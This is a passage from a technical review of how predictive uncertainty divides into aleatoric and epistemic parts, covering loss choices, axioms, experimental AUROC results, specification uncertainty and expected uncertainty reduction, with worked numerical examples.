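| Mean | Draw | Reverse mutual information | 0.737 | 0.103 |
| Draw | Another draw | Expected pairwise KL divergence | 1.268 | 0.194 |
| Mean | Mean | None (always zero) | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information, the E defined by T − A, measures epistemic uncertainty when the truth is a distribution drawn from the posterior and the forecast is the average of those distributions. Reverse mutual information measures the loss from reporting a single draw when the average is the truth. Expected pairwise KL divergence uses separate draws for the truth and the forecast. Using the average for both amounts to assuming that the model is exactly right, so epistemic uncertainty is zero and all of T is aleatoric.

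The pairwise measure is always the sum of the other two. At input 2, the expected loss is 1 bit for a forecaster who reports the average and 1.737 bits for one who reports a random draw. The difference of 0.737 bits is the reverse mutual information. The pairwise measure is therefore the right regret for a system that answers with one randomly chosen network, but it is too large for a system that averages its networks. The pairwise measure and reverse mutual information both become infinite if a single draw gives zero probability to an outcome that the average allows, which can happen when an ensemble member is extremely confident.

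The choice of measure matters much less under squared loss. Squared distance is symmetric, so the first two measures both equal the posterior variance of the mean, and the pairwise measure is twice that. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) derives the doubled variance for ensembles that predict numbers. All three measures rank inputs in the same order, so switching between them would only require changing the threshold.

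In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2025) similarly sort the log-loss measures by which model makes the prediction and how one approximates the truth. They found in their experiments that the measure should match the predicting model when new inputs resemble the training data. Kotelevskii and Panov tested different ways of approximating the truth and the forecast and found that none was consistently best.

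### Which measure works for which task

Kotelevskii and Panov trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, and used them for two tasks. In *out-of-distribution detection*, a measure should be higher on unfamiliar images than on images like the training data. In *misclassification detection*, it should be higher on images that the model gets wrong. Both tasks are scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of the kind to be detected gets a higher value than a randomly chosen image of the other kind. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The epistemic column shows the average over the three nonzero kinds of measure in the previous table.

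| Training data | Images to detect | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | 0.714 | 0.776 | 0.742 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.849 | 0.740 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | Its own errors | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | Its own errors | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.868 |
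| CIFAR-10 with noisy labels | Its own errors | 0.810 | 0.744 | 0.810 |

Epistemic measures did best on blurred versions of the training categories, but worse than aleatoric measures on house numbers. This is surprising because unfamiliar images are supposed to be the typical case of epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty was never far from the best. Aleatoric and total uncertainty were also better than epistemic measures at finding errors, except on clean CIFAR-10, where all three were nearly equal.

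Kotelevskii and Panov explain the result for house numbers with the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and is given a photograph of a pigeon. Unlike a blurred photograph of a dog, the pigeon has no correct label among the classes, so there is no true probability that it is a cat and no true regret for E to estimate. Out-of-distribution detection with new categories is therefore a weak test of E as a measure of regret, even if E turns out to be useful for such detection.

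Another reason may be that the estimates overlap. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof et al., ICLR Blogposts 2025) cites tests by Mucsányi and colleagues on twelve methods. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.8 to 0.999, so both ranked inputs in nearly the same order. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

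Kotelevskii and Panov also varied the loss used for training. Measures that matched the training loss gave consistently good results, while mismatched ones sometimes did poorly. The finding does not cover 0/1 loss, the most common way to judge a classifier, which they left out because gradient methods cannot train on it.

The 2025 experiments by Hofman and colleagues compared losses within the epistemic part. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect images from three other datasets, with three ways of approximating the posterior. These are the AUROC scores with an ensemble:

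| Unfamiliar images | Log loss | Brier score | 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Log loss did best in all nine combinations of dataset and posterior, but it never beat the Brier score by more than 0.013. The 0/1 version was well behind. It is zero wherever all the ensemble members choose the same category, so it cannot rank those images against each other.

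That same property was an advantage in *active learning*, where a model chooses which examples people should label next. Hofman and colleagues started with a few labelled images from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and several medical collections, and let the model request more according to E. The 0/1 version gave the lowest error rate on every dataset in the main paper. They suggest that labelling an image adds little information about its category when all plausible models already agree on it. The test also scored models by error rate, which matches the 0/1 measure, so a different version might have done best if the test had used log loss.

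### Axioms for epistemic uncertainty

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, start from properties that any good measure should have, whatever the task. Their measures apply to a second-order distribution, which for a yes/no outcome is a distribution over the probability of "yes". In simplified form, the axioms are:

- No measure is negative.
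- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when all the probability is on one value of θ.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are largest for the uniform distribution.
- Spreading the distribution out without moving its mean does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty. (A strict version says that it raises them.)
- Shifting the distribution towards the centre does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty, with a similar strict version.
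- Shifting the distribution without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

Mutual information conflicts with the axiom about the uniform distribution. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, total uncertainty is 1 bit, with 0.279 bits epistemic and 0.721 aleatoric. If θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, the whole bit is epistemic. Wimmer and colleagues find this backwards, since someone who has narrowed the possibilities to two knows more than someone who has ruled nothing out. They accept the mathematics but conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

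The second case describes a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed. Its owner knows a lot about it, but learning θ would determine every future flip. Learning θ for a coin of completely unknown bias would usually leave some randomness, so it reduces predictive uncertainty less.

The axiom about the uniform distribution also conflicts with the axiom about spreading. If θ is uniformly distributed and each value is replaced by 1 with probability θ and by 0 otherwise, the result is equal point masses at 0 and 1. The expected replacement for each θ is θ itself, so this is a mean-preserving spread. Under the strict spreading axiom, the two point masses therefore have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, which contradicts the axiom that the uniform distribution has the most. Under the weaker spreading axiom, the two distributions would need to have equal epistemic uncertainty.

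The conflict does not depend on log loss. A mean-preserving spread leaves T unchanged, because T depends only on the mean forecast, and it cannot raise A, because A is the average of a concave function. E = T − A therefore cannot fall, whatever the loss. Under squared loss, for example, E is 1/12 for the uniform distribution and 1/4 for the two point masses.

By the same argument, mutual information satisfies even the strict version of the spreading axiom, although Wimmer and colleagues also state that it violates the axiom, and Toure and Stephens repeat this. Wimmer and colleagues' example compares equal point masses at 0.45 and 0.95, which have mean 0.70, with the uniform distribution, which has mean 0.50. Because the means differ, neither distribution is a spread of the other in the sense the axiom requires. Mutual information rises from 0.242 bits for the point masses to 0.279 bits for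 the uniform distribution.

Mutual information violates the axiom about shifts. Wimmer and colleagues compare uniform distributions on the intervals from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85, and report epistemic values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Their formula gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect in this example is much smaller than they report. The effect is large near 0 and 1. For example, mutual information is about five times as high for the pair 0.01 and 0.11 as for the pair 0.45 and 0.55.

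They also object to adding the two parts. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If both use the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even for a very noisy outcome. On this view, T − E can be at most a lower bound on the true noise. The objection holds if we read A as the true noise A*(x), but A is the noise the model expects under its posterior. For example, a forecaster who thinks every coin bias is equally plausible expects most coins to be noisy.

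They trained ensembles and another kind of approximate posterior on 1% to 100% of the images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The number of training images cannot change how ambiguous the test images are, yet the aleatoric estimate started high and then fell in three of the four cases as the training set grew. An aleatoric estimate from a small dataset is therefore poor evidence that more data will not help.

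### Disagreement about what to measure

In an ICLR Blogposts article, Kirchhof and colleagues use the two point masses at 0 and 1 to show that established definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict one another. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models about the outcome, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models that still fit, it is close to zero, because only two remain. A third definition uses the density of training data near the input, so the answer depends on how much data the model has seen there. The article attributes the near-zero answer to the axioms of Wimmer and colleagues. Counting models does give that answer, but the spreading axiom gives the opposite one.

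Franc and Paplham respond to the axioms with an argument about decisions. E is exactly the regret that the forecaster expects, so it is the right quantity for someone who incurs a fixed loss by abstaining and otherwise incurs the regret. They suggest that the axioms may not fit this task. This is a good defence of using E to decide when to abstain, although E is only as reliable as the posterior. It does not show that E measures how much the forecaster knows, and a researcher who wants to count the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out needs another quantity.

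Part of the disagreement is about whether a uniform distribution represents ignorance. In their 2024 paper, Hofman and colleagues note that the same uniform distribution describes both a person who knows nothing about a coin and one who knows that the coin came from a factory that makes every bias equally often. Uniformity also depends on the choice of variables. A uniform distribution over a network's weights generally gives a non-uniform distribution over its forecasts, and a different one at each input.

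They propose *credal sets*, sets of plausible distributions with no weights attached, as an alternative. One existing measure takes the highest entropy in the set as total uncertainty and the lowest as aleatoric. If every bias of the coin is possible, total uncertainty is 1 bit and aleatoric uncertainty is 0 bits, so the whole bit is epistemic, as the axiom about the uniform distribution requires. But Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that no split for credal sets yet has all the desired properties, and that the parts obtained by subtraction violate most of them.

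Alamri and colleagues treat the axioms as choices of loss. They prove that E stays the same under every shift if and only if the generator φ is quadratic, as it is for squared loss. If two probabilities a small distance h either side of a get equal weight, E is about ½h²φ″(a), which can be the same at every a only if φ″ is constant. Requiring the shift axiom therefore means choosing squared loss.

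The drawback of squared loss is that it limits the regret from forecasting a probability close to 0 for something that happens half the time. That regret is never more than 0.25, whereas under log loss it has no upper limit. Alamri and colleagues point out that, for a yes/no outcome, no quadratic generator can give an unlimited penalty of this kind. Toure and Stephens reach a related conclusion about rare categories, where their measure doesn't vanish because it is sensitive to the mean. They think this sensitivity is worth giving up the shift axiom for when the rare category is the dangerous one.

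For predictions of numbers, the location of the mean is no longer a problem, but the noise level matters. Fishkov and colleagues moved the predicted means of a posterior from between −1 and 1 to between 1 and 3, and none of the measures they considered changed. When they raised the predicted variances from between 1 and 2 to between 2 and 3, the squared-loss epistemic measures stayed the same and most of the others fell. Under log loss, the measures fall because a given error in the mean adds less loss when the predicted variance is larger.

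## Checking that the split is well defined

The proof that E is never negative assumes that the averages behind T and A exist, that both use the same posterior, and that past data help predict the new outcome only through θ. Published calculations sometimes break one of these assumptions, and the result can then be infinite, negative or far too large. Even when all three hold, the size of E depends on what the forecaster treats as θ and as x.

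### Finite expected losses

Suppose the outcome is normal with unknown mean μ and unknown variance σ², and the loss is squared error. The standard posterior here is the *normal-inverse-gamma* distribution. It gives σ² an inverse-gamma distribution with shape α and scale β, and it gives μ, for each value of σ², a normal distribution with variance σ²/κ. Each observation adds 1 to κ and one half to α. The closed forms for squared loss become

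A = posterior average of σ² = β/(α − 1)

E = posterior variance of μ = β/(κ(α − 1))

T = β(κ + 1)/(κ(α − 1))

All three formulas need α > 1. The predictive distribution is a Student's t with 2α degrees of freedom, as *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) notes, and a t distribution has a finite variance only if it has more than two degrees of freedom. For α ≤ 1, extreme outcomes are probable enough to make the expected squared error infinite for every forecast, so no forecast is better than any other, and T − A is undefined because both terms are infinite.

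Small samples easily cause this. With the common vague prior, whose density is proportional to 1/σ², n observations give α = (n − 1)/2 and κ = n. Three observations give α = 1, so there is no finite split. With a fourth, α = 1.5, and if their sample variance is 1, T is 3.75, of which 3 is aleatoric and 0.75 epistemic.

One remedy is to use a loss that grows more slowly with the error. Under log loss, the split exists for any α above zero, and after three observations E is about 0.40 nats, whatever their values, as long as they differ.

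Another remedy is to force α above 1. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) describes a neural network that outputs the four parameters of the posterior for each input, and gives the formulas for A and E only for α > 1. *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) uses such a network, with α restricted to values above 1, to date manuscripts from images of their script. The restriction guarantees that A and E are finite, but they are very sensitive to α when it is close to 1. For example, A is 10β at α = 1.1 and 100β at α = 1.01.

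*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing expected loss with the size of the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the probability. The paper's example is the Cauchy distribution, a t with one degree of freedom. Some Cauchy distributions are more concentrated than others, but none has a variance to compare. The smallest region holding 50% of the probability is an interval of length 2 for a Cauchy with scale 1, and of length 6 for one with scale 3. In the paper's tests of selective prediction, this measure compared favourably with variance and entropy. It doesn't replace T − A, though, because a region of outcomes and a region of parameter values have different units and can't be added. Its epistemic part is the spread of beliefs about θ, not the loss that comes from not knowing θ.

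Heinrich proved that no loss has the mode of a continuous distribution as its Bayes action, so a forecaster who wants the single most likely value of a continuous quantity cannot compute T.

### One posterior for both terms

Suppose a forecaster takes total uncertainty T from a single network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and aleatoric uncertainty A from an ensemble whose two members give 0.6 and 0.8. Under log loss, T is 0.469 bits and A is 0.846 bits, so epistemic uncertainty E = T − A would be −0.377 bits. If T also comes from the ensemble, it is 0.881 bits and E is 0.035 bits.

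A mislabelled formula has the same effect. The manuscript-dating paper (which writes ν for κ) labels β/(κ(α − 1)) the total predictive variance and β/(α − 1) the aleatoric part. With α = 2, β = 1 and κ = 4, the "total" is 0.25 and the aleatoric part is 1, so subtracting gives an epistemic part of −0.75. The 0.25 is actually the epistemic part, and the total is 1.25.

A mismatch can also inflate E without making it negative. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) covers neural networks that model how atoms interact, and uses mutual information to choose new training data. It computes A from the members of an ensemble, each of which predicts a normal distribution, and T from a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the ensemble's mixture. A normal distribution has the highest entropy of any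 distribution with its variance, so this substitution can only raise T, and therefore E. If two members predict means of −10 and 10, each with a variance of 1, the formula gives an E of 2.31 nats. But finding out which of two equally likely members is right can't provide more than ln 2 (0.69) nats of information.

### Past data and the new outcome

The formula for A uses p(y | x, θ), which leaves out the past data. That is correct for a coin with bias θ, because once θ is known, past flips give no more information about the next one.

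Computing A from p(y | x, θ) is wrong for a machine that repeats its last result with probability θ. If the last result was heads and θ is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, the forecast of heads is 0.8 and T is 0.722 bits. Someone who knows θ but ignores the last result would put heads at 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, so E would be −0.278. The right formula also conditions on the past, using p(y | x, θ, D). The probability of heads is then 0.7 or 0.9, A is 0.675 bits and E is 0.047. Including the last result in x gives the same values. The same problem can arise when predicting tomorrow's temperature or a patient's next blood pressure reading, since both depend on earlier readings.

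A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti helps identify the safe cases. A sequence is *exchangeable* if the forecaster considers every reordering of it equally probable. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, explains that for exchangeable repeats, a forecaster who knows only the long-run frequency of an outcome must use that frequency as its probability on the next repeat. Coin flips are exchangeable, with the bias as θ. The sticky machine's results are not, because two heads followed by two tails are more probable than four alternating results.

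### Continuous outcomes under log loss

Continuous outcomes have probability densities, which can be greater than 1 and which change with the unit of measurement. Under log loss, T and A then become *differential entropies*, which replace the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral:

h(p) = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy

A normal distribution with variance σ² has a differential entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²) nats, which is negative if σ is below about 0.24.

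In the linear regression example with ten observations, the noise variance is 1, and at x = 3 the posterior variance of the mean is 0.91. Suppose y is a length in metres. In nats, the split under log loss is:

| Unit of y | T | A | E | E as a share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 1.74 | 1.42 | 0.32 | 19% |
| Centimetres | 6.35 | 6.02 | 0.32 | 5% |
| Kilometres | −5.17 | −5.49 | 0.32 | −6% |

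The share of uncertainty that is epistemic therefore has no meaning here. Under squared loss, however, the share is 48% in every unit, because changing the unit multiplies both T and E by the square of the conversion factor.

Under log loss, changing the unit adds a term to the loss that depends only on the outcome. Alamri and colleagues note that adding such a term changes the entropy but not the regret. E stays the same because the term changes the expected loss by the same amount whether or not the forecaster knows θ, so it cancels in T − A. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) treats differential entropy as meaningless by itself, while differences between differential entropies still give mutual information. Schweighofer and colleagues call differential entropy a relative measure rather than an absolute one.

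Changing the unit of length adds the same constant to T at every input, so it doesn't alter which inputs look most uncertain. A nonlinear change of scale can alter this. Suppose one house should sell for about 100,000, give or take 20%, and another for about 1,000,000, give or take 10%. T is 0.69 nats higher for the cheaper house if the forecast is for the logarithm of the price, but 1.61 nats higher for the more expensive house if it is for the price itself. A forecaster who abstains on the house with the higher T would therefore abstain on a different house on each scale, though each house's E is the same on both.

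### What counts as θ

University of Dundee's *Types of uncertainty* describes a roulette wheel that one person spins while another looks away. Before the spin, both are uncertain because of chance. Afterwards, the person who looked away is uncertain only because they lack information the other has, but they still give every number equal probability.

How much of T counts as epistemic depends on which unknowns the forecaster includes in θ. Let z be a hidden cause that the model has so far treated as noise. The chain rule of mutual information gives

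I(y; θ, z) = I(y; θ) + I(y; z | θ)

The epistemic part is I(y; θ, z) if both θ and z count as parameters, and I(y; θ) if only θ does. T is the same either way, because relabelling z adds no information. Counting z as a parameter therefore moves I(y; z | θ) from A to E. The other losses behave similarly, because revealing z as well as θ never raises the expected loss.

The split depends on what θ includes. For the coin of completely unknown bias, T is 1 bit, with 0.279 bits epistemic and 0.721 aleatoric when θ is the bias alone. If the bias and the initial spin together determine how the coin lands, and θ includes both, A is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. A forecaster could even count the outcome itself as a parameter, which would make E equal T for every prediction. Fowlie gives the example of a program that prints 0 or 1, either by computing the 10,000th binary digit of pi or by drawing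 on a random source. Someone who can't compute the digit is at 50% in both cases, so learning which kind of program it is doesn't help. E is therefore zero if θ is only the kind of program, but positive if θ also includes the value of the digit.

The same question arises in practice with hierarchical models. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients stay in hospital. Hospital averages vary around a national mean with a variance of 4, and patients within a hospital vary around its average with a variance of 9. Given data from many hospitals, the posterior variance of the national mean is 0.2. For a patient at a new hospital, T under squared loss is 13.2. E is 0.2 if θ contains only the national mean, and 4.2 if θ also contains the new hospital's average.

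Which split to use depends on what data the forecaster could collect. Records from ten patients at the new hospital would cut the 4.2 to about 0.74. If data can come only from other hospitals, no amount of it can remove more than 0.2.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that labelling an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic is a modelling choice. Their definition depends on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty, so two modellers studying the same structure can assign different labels, and a label can change when a new instrument becomes available. They think the labels are still useful within a model for marking which uncertainties are worth working on. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list this as a separate school of thought, in which practitioners use the two words only to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

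The choice of split matters when a decision depends on several outcomes. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's main warning is that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent. Take three backup pumps, each with a 10% chance of failing when needed. If that 10% is pure chance, all three fail together with probability 0.001. Suppose instead that all three share an unknown failure probability, equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The forecast for any one pump is still 10%, but the probability that all three fail is about 0.0034. An engineer who treats the shared unknown as separate noise in each pump underestimates that probability by a factor of more than three.

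The National Academies panel on earthquake hazard called the split's dependence on the chosen models undesirable and questioned whether the split was needed at all. A nuclear safety study from PNNL, a US national laboratory, aimed to check whether its conclusions still held after the inputs were relabelled, which is a sensible check for any result that relies on the split.

Dividing E among several causes adds another choice, the order in which to reveal them, because the shares can depend on it. Suppose two independent hidden switches are each equally likely to be up or down, and the outcome is "yes" if they match. Learning the first switch removes no uncertainty about the outcome, and learning the second removes a full bit, so whichever switch is revealed second accounts for the whole bit. Alamri and colleagues use this kind of division, revealing the training data first, to separate the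 disagreement among trained networks into a part due to the data and a part due to random choices during training, such as the initial weights.

### What counts as the input

Naming a hidden cause as a parameter moves loss from A to E and leaves T unchanged, whereas observing it before predicting makes it part of x and lowers T on average. The difference matters most when the forecaster can ask about the cause. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that uncertainty from an ambiguous question looks irreducible if a system must answer at once, but becomes reducible if the system can ask a follow-up question.

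Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, build this into the split. They write z for the user's intent, meaning the full question that x describes only in part, and assume that once z is known, x adds nothing. Under log loss, T has three parts:

H(y) = H(y | z, θ) + I(y; z | θ) + I(y; θ)

The middle term is *specification uncertainty*, the expected gain from learning what the user meant. The first term is the *residual aleatoric* uncertainty that remains after learning this. These two terms sum to the usual A, and the last term is the usual E.

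Suppose a user asks "Did they win?" about a team that played twice last week, and is equally likely to mean either match. Two parameter values are equally plausible. For the first match, one gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.7. For the second match, both give 0.1. The forecast of "yes" is 0.45, and T is 0.993 bits. Of this, 0.007 bits is epistemic, 0.413 is specification uncertainty and 0.572 is residual. Asking which match the user means would remove a good part of the uncertainty, but the usual split would report 0.985 bits as aleatoric, which looks like a reason to abstain.

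The answer to that question is worth 0.397 bits, slightly less than the middle term's 0.413, because the middle term measures the gain for someone who already knows θ, and the forecaster still won't know it after asking. Vashurin and colleagues derive both versions and show that, under log loss, the gain with θ known is never smaller than the gain without it, provided the intent and the parameters are independent. A forecaster deciding whether to ask needs the smaller value.

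Earlier methods by Hou and colleagues and by Walha and colleagues also generated clarifications of a question, but used a single model. They called the uncertainty left after clarification epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that if the answer is random, some of this uncertainty would remain even for a perfect model, so calling it epistemic would wrongly imply that a better model could remove it. Their argument is convincing, and it is another case where the label depends on what information one imagines being revealed.

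In their experiments, four different multimodal models acted as posterior draws. For each written input, GPT-5.6 Luna proposed five clarifications, and every model answered under every clarification. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning before computing entropies. They used the same draws for every term, so the three parts add up to T exactly.

The main test was whether each part of the split could identify underspecified inputs. These were written or spoken passages without the sentences that contained the answer, ambiguous questions, and photographs with a larger rather than a smaller area hidden. The last column shows T computed the usual way, without clarifications. All values are AUROC.

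| Underspecified inputs | Specification | Residual | Epistemic | Ordinary T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written passages | 0.787 | 0.540 | 0.523 | 0.780 |
| Spoken passages | 0.774 | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.743 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.602 | 0.535 | 0.440 | 0.500 |
| Photographs (VQS) | 0.661 | 0.542 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 0.690 | 0.529 | 0.491 | 0.581 |

Specification uncertainty scored highest in every row, but on written passages it barely beat ordinary T, which takes much less computation. Its lead over ordinary T was larger on ambiguous questions and photographs, at 0.10 to 0.13. It also worked with a single model, scoring 0.77 or 0.78 on written passages for each of the four. The epistemic term is always zero for a single model, because it measures disagreement between different sets of parameters.

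In five of six text comparisons, the residual part was the best of the three at finding wrong answers to clear questions. Ordinary T did better still in all six, by 0.03 to 0.06. So the three-part split helps decide whether to ask, but these results give no reason to prefer it for deciding whether to trust an answer.

Guessing what the user meant is a poor substitute for asking. When the researchers removed the key sentences, the four models' combined accuracy fell from 92% to 36%, and averaging over the guessed clarifications raised it only to 47%. The experiments did not measure how much a real user's reply would help.

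The estimates also depend on the model that proposes the clarifications. Pairs of inputs and outcomes don't determine how A divides between specification and residual uncertainty. If the right answer is "yes" for half of the people who type the same question, they may all mean the same thing and face a random outcome, or each half may mean a different thing with a fixed answer. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can underestimate specification uncertainty if its clarifications vary less than users' real intentions, and overestimate it if its clarifications are implausible.

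## What more data would remove, and what it would not

Many papers follow Kendall and Gal in treating epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would remove. On that reading, a large E is a reason to collect more data and a large A is a reason not to. Whether this is good advice depends on the model, where the data come from, and what else the forecaster could change.

### An exact Bayesian forecaster with a correct model

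On average, more data lowers E and leaves A unchanged if the forecaster updates exactly, the prior and model are correct, and the observations bear on the outcome only through θ. For the coin that nobody has flipped, under squared loss, T is 0.25, A is 0.167 and E is 0.083. After one flip, whichever side comes up, T falls to 0.222 and E to 0.056, while A stays at 0.167.

This is general. Averaged over the observations that the forecaster expects, the next posterior equals the current one. A is the posterior average of a fixed function of θ (the loss that would remain at that θ), so its expected value after an observation is its present value. The forecast p(y | x, D) is also a posterior average and also stays the same in expectation. T is a concave function of the forecast, so its expected value can fall but cannot rise. Since E = T − A, the two fall together:

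T − average T after m observations = E − average E after m observations

If the observations eventually determine the probabilities p(y | x, θ) at the input, epistemic uncertainty E tends to zero. The current value of E then equals the fall in total uncertainty T that the forecaster expects from unlimited data.

A single observation can go the other way. Suppose a coin has landed heads on all of its first eight flips. With a flat prior, the posterior is a Beta(9,1) distribution, which means a density proportional to θ⁸. These are the values under squared loss before and after one more flip, rounded to four places:

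| | Forecast probability | T | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 0.0900 | 0.0818 | 0.0082 |
| After heads | 0.9 | 0.0826 | 0.0758 | 0.0069 |
| After tails | 0.1 | 0.1488 | 0.1364 | 0.0124 |
| Average after one flip | | 0.0893 | 0.0818 | 0.0074 |

Seeing tails raises E by half, because it makes a wider range of biases plausible. The forecaster has still learned something, since E was low before partly because no tails had turned up.

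The averages in the last row use the forecaster's own 90% probability of heads. If the coin is fair, the next flip raises all three quantities on average, to 0.116 for T, 0.106 for A and 0.0096 for E. After many flips, T and A both approach 0.25. So the forecaster expects A to stay constant on average, but it may not.

How the aleatoric estimate A changes as the training set grows gives a rough check on a model. A single fall, like those that Wimmer and colleagues saw, could be chance. But if A drifts in the same direction on many problems, either the average noise level under the prior is wrong or the updating is far from Bayesian.

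### Data from the wrong place

Unlimited data can also leave E well above zero when the model is correct. Take the earlier linear regression with the same noise and priors, but make all n observations at x = 1. They pin down the sum of intercept and slope but say nothing about the difference between them. Under squared loss, the epistemic part at x = 3 is

E = 2 + 8/(1 + 2n)

After ten observations, the epistemic uncertainty E is 2.38. Unlimited further observations at x = 1 would lower it only to 2, but one observation at x = −1 instead would lower it to 1.05.

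*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In region A the labels are fair coin flips whatever the bit is, and in region B every label equals the bit. All the training data come from region A, but the forecaster must predict a label in region B. Under log loss, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it epistemic, however many examples arrive from region A. One labelled example from region B reduces it to zero.

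Young uses the case to prove that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both mutual information and whatever more training data would remove, though both definitions are common. Mutual information counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, but the reducibility definition counts it as aleatoric because more training data would not remove it, even though a forecaster who knew the hidden bit would face no uncertainty.

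Young's remedy is to specify which source of data would reduce the uncertainty. More data from the same source would remove "sample-reducible" uncertainty, while only data from another source would remove "mechanism-reducible" uncertainty. After ten observations in the regression example, the sample-reducible part is 0.38 and the mechanism-reducible part is 2. A system that reports only their sum does not show whether it needs more data from the same source or data from a different one.

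Less extreme versions of this case behave similarly. If one training example in a thousand comes from region B, the expected E is still 0.90 bits after a hundred examples and 0.37 bits after a thousand. Young also gives a noisy version, in which labels in region B match the hidden bit 90% of the time. E is then 0.531 bits, the same as for input 2 in the earlier three-input example, and no amount of data from region A changes it. Ten labels from region B would bring it below 0.01 bits.

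Young also argues that data from the usual source generically increase E. In a test with Gaussian processes (probability distributions over curves), E at an input outside the range of the data rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of observations went from 2 to 32. This is consistent with the proof above because θ in the test specifies only which of two scales the curve has outside that range, not the curve itself. The observations therefore inform the forecaster about the new outcome directly, as with the machine that tends to repeat its last result. If θ included the curve, E could not rise on average.

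Most practitioners would probably reply that they only meant "reducible by some data". Young accepts this but points out that working systems often act on the stronger claim, for example by sending inputs with high epistemic uncertainty for more sampling from the same source. That criticism is fair, but it is weaker against a learner that can choose its inputs freely, since it could sample from region B.

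### Expected uncertainty reduction

Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducibility without mentioning θ. Their *expected uncertainty reduction* is

EUR(m) = T now − average T after m further observations

The average is over data that the real source would produce, and the later T comes from the learning method the forecaster will use. The loss, the learning method and the data source therefore determine the value. The method need not be Bayesian, so the definition also covers random forests and ordinary neural networks. As m grows without limit, EUR becomes the reducible part of T, and the rest of T is the irreducible part.

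In the regression example, the limit is 0.38 if the new observations all come from x = 1 and 2.38 if they come from a range of inputs. E is 2.38 in both cases.

EUR can also be negative. Suppose we start from a flat prior and see one flip of a fair coin. Under log loss, T is 0.918 bits, A is 0.721 and E is 0.197. With more flips the forecast will approach one half, where T is 1 bit. T will therefore rise by 0.082 bits, although we would expect it to fall by 0.197 based on mutual information.

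Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that mutual information is the estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty with the smallest expected squared error under the posterior, provided enough data would single out one value of θ. The estimate can still be inaccurate, just as total uncertainty can be an inaccurate estimate of true risk. They measured the error with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, for a fair coin and for normally distributed numbers, averaging over 50 random datasets. The error was large for small datasets and shrank as they grew. Both models could represent the truth and were updated exactly, so all of the error came from simulating future data with a forecast that was still wrong.

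In some published active learning experiments, mutual information was a less accurate estimate of the reduction in T from more data than assuming that all of T would disappear. Yet choosing examples by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing them by T. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because mutual information also estimates how much information the next observation will give about θ.

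After one flip of the coin, the model's estimate of how much information the next flip will give about the bias, on average, is 0.197 bits. If the coin is fair, the true expected gain is 0.123 bits, so the estimate is 0.074 too high. As an estimate of the long-run fall in T, the same 0.197 is off by 0.279. A learner that picks a few examples at a time mainly needs the short-run figure. The explanation fits the evidence, but Bickford Smith and colleagues checked it only in their simple models and do not claim that it holds everywhere. Their earlier work found that it is often better still to choose data that are informative about the predictions of interest rather than about the parameters.

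They advise dropping the infinite-data split and estimating EUR for the amount of data, m, that one could really collect. This still requires simulating the new data with the model, and the error is likely to grow with m.

### Apparent noise from a model that is too simple

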